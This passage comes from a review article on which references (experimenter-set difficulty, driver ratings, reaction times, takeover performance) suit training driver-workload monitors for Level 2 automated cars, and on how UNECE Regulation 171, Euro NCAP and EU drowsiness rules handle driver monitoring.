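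Drivers reported more mental demand, time pressure and effort in the city than in the countryside, and more time pressure with 4 seconds' notice than with 12. A workload index calculated from theta and alpha brain activity showed no effect of setting or notice time. Gomaa and colleagues concluded that the index was not mature enough for driving because drivers' movements disturb the recordings.

In their other experiment, Gomaa and colleagues showed 29 people the takeover warning either on the windscreen or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. Drivers missed 3 requests on the windscreen and 15 on the tablet. The overall TLX score did not differ significantly (p = 0.43), although drivers rated physical demand, time pressure and frustration higher with the tablet. Gomaa and colleagues recommend the windscreen in several situations because of drivers' reactions and the quality of their driving.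 Training a system only on the overall TLX score would have given little basis for choosing the windscreen.

Workload ratings make a better reference when other measures support them. *Workload Assessment of Human-Machine Interface* (Liu, Figalová and colleagues, 2024) compared three Level 2 dashboard designs that drivers in an earlier study had rated differently for workload. Twenty-four people used all three in a simulator. The clearest design had the lowest workload ratings, the highest RMSSD and the smallest skin responses, all of which indicate the lowest load.

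The two signals conflicted for the middle design, which had clear icons but no feedback when the system failed to switch on. Its RMSSD was about the same as that of the worst design, while its skin response was close to that of the best. A monitor would therefore classify this dashboard as hard or easy to use depending on which signal it was trained on. The differences were also small, and the analysis appears to treat hundreds of recordings from 24 people as independent, which makes the p-values too low.

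### Reaction and takeover times

A system can learn from drivers' performance without asking them anything. In *Steering through Time*, Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026) measured the time from a takeover request to the driver's first steering, braking or accelerating. Their 38 participants are very probably the same people as in the takeover study by Azimi and colleagues, where drivers encountered a pedestrian or a crashed car after a conversation, a memory task or no task. The study was a pilot and did not train any software, but its results show what software could learn from takeover times.

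All four significant differences in takeover time were between a pedestrian condition and a crashed-car condition. Within each event, takeover times did not differ significantly between the three tasks. Software trained on these times would therefore learn mainly which hazard had appeared, and a monitoring system cannot detect that in advance.

In the ratings that Azimi and colleagues analysed, the memory task scored as slightly less demanding than no task. For the same drives, the memory task would be labelled as the higher load according to the difficulty set by the experimenter and as the lower load according to the ratings, while takeover times would show no reliable difference.

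The pilot also collected a week of wristband recordings. Differences between people accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation in RMSSD (a measure of heart rate variability) during sleep, but only 39 per cent of the variation in daily stress ratings. A monitor could therefore learn a driver's normal RMSSD over several nights and look for departures from it, whichever reference it was trained on.

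### What each reference can support

| Reference | What good predictions would show | What the reference can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty set by the experimenter | The sensors can tell these situations apart | Whether the driver tried, struggled or gave up |
| Driver's rating | The software can predict how demanding a drive feels | Load that the driver does not notice or does not count |
| DRT reaction time | The software can predict slow responses to a small signal | Whether the driver has too much or too little to do |
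| Takeover performance | The software can predict who will take over badly in such an event | The driver's state when nothing happens |

The main argument for training on task difficulty set by the experimenter is control. The experimenter knows the label in advance, every second of the recording has one, and another laboratory can repeat the task. This is a reasonable way to check that a new sensor works at all. It suits supervised driving less well, because an experimenter who labelled automation as "low load" would be assuming what the system is meant to measure.

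Ratings are inexpensive to collect, and they are the only one of the four measures that records how the drive feels. A carmaker that wants to know whether a dashboard tires or annoys drivers should ask them. But software trained on ratings will also learn the effects of other things that influence them, such as physical effort or trust in the car, and it will underestimate the work of supervising if drivers do.

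The detection response task (DRT) supplies far more labels than a questionnaire. Researchers would need it only while collecting the training data, so the car's owner would never have to press a button. A late response can mean that the driver is overloaded or bored, but this ambiguity matters less for some purposes. The driver is a risk in either case, and a monitor could learn to detect both. It could not choose the right remedy, though, because an overloaded driver needs fewer demands and a bored one may need something to do.

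Takeover performance is the measure closest to a safety system's purpose. But each takeover gives only one label, and performance depends on traffic and warning time as well as on the driver. In the study by Liang and colleagues, even drivers' own sense of spare capacity left most of the variation in takeover time unexplained.

Kanakapura Sriranga and colleagues conclude that objective measures alone cannot classify workload, and recommend combining them with ratings. Averaging the two into a single label, however, can hide disagreement between them. If a driver's workload rating falls by half a standard deviation with automation on and reaction time rises by the same amount, the average does not change. Software trained on that label would learn to ignore situations in which drivers feel at ease but respond late. Training it to predict the rating and the reaction time separately would keep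 that information.

### What the rules require

Regulators have mostly avoided the problem by requiring cars to monitor behaviour instead of workload. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which came into force on 22 September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes to check that the driver remains engaged, and to warn a driver who does not.

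The UN's vehicle experts are still revising these provisions. A working party adopted draft amendments in 2026 and sent them for a vote that June, according to a meeting record on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. Norway's representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but feared that allowing more hands-off driving would bring these systems too close to automated driving. Another 2026 proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* summarises, clarifies how cars should monitor the driver's state and assess whether the driver is looking in the right place. A further proposal on the site covers visual engagement on motorway-like roads and drivers who stop responding.

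Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, takes a similar approach in its 2026 protocol. It gives cars credit for tracking the driver's eyes and head to detect distraction and fatigue, and for acting when the driver does not respond. Neither Euro NCAP nor Regulation 171 uses workload ratings as the standard for a monitor.

Rules based on a driver's observable behavior are easier to test than rules based on self-reported workload. An inspector can have someone look at a phone for a set number of seconds and check whether the car gives a warning, whereas the NASA-TLX has no agreed threshold to test against. But rules based on behavior can miss a driver who keeps both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road while thinking about something else.

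The European Union's 2021 requirements for drowsiness warnings define the warning level on a self-report measure, the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The car must warn the driver at a level equivalent to 8, which means sleepy and needing some effort to stay awake. Manufacturers can use this rating because each number describes a recognisable state, unlike a NASA-TLX score.
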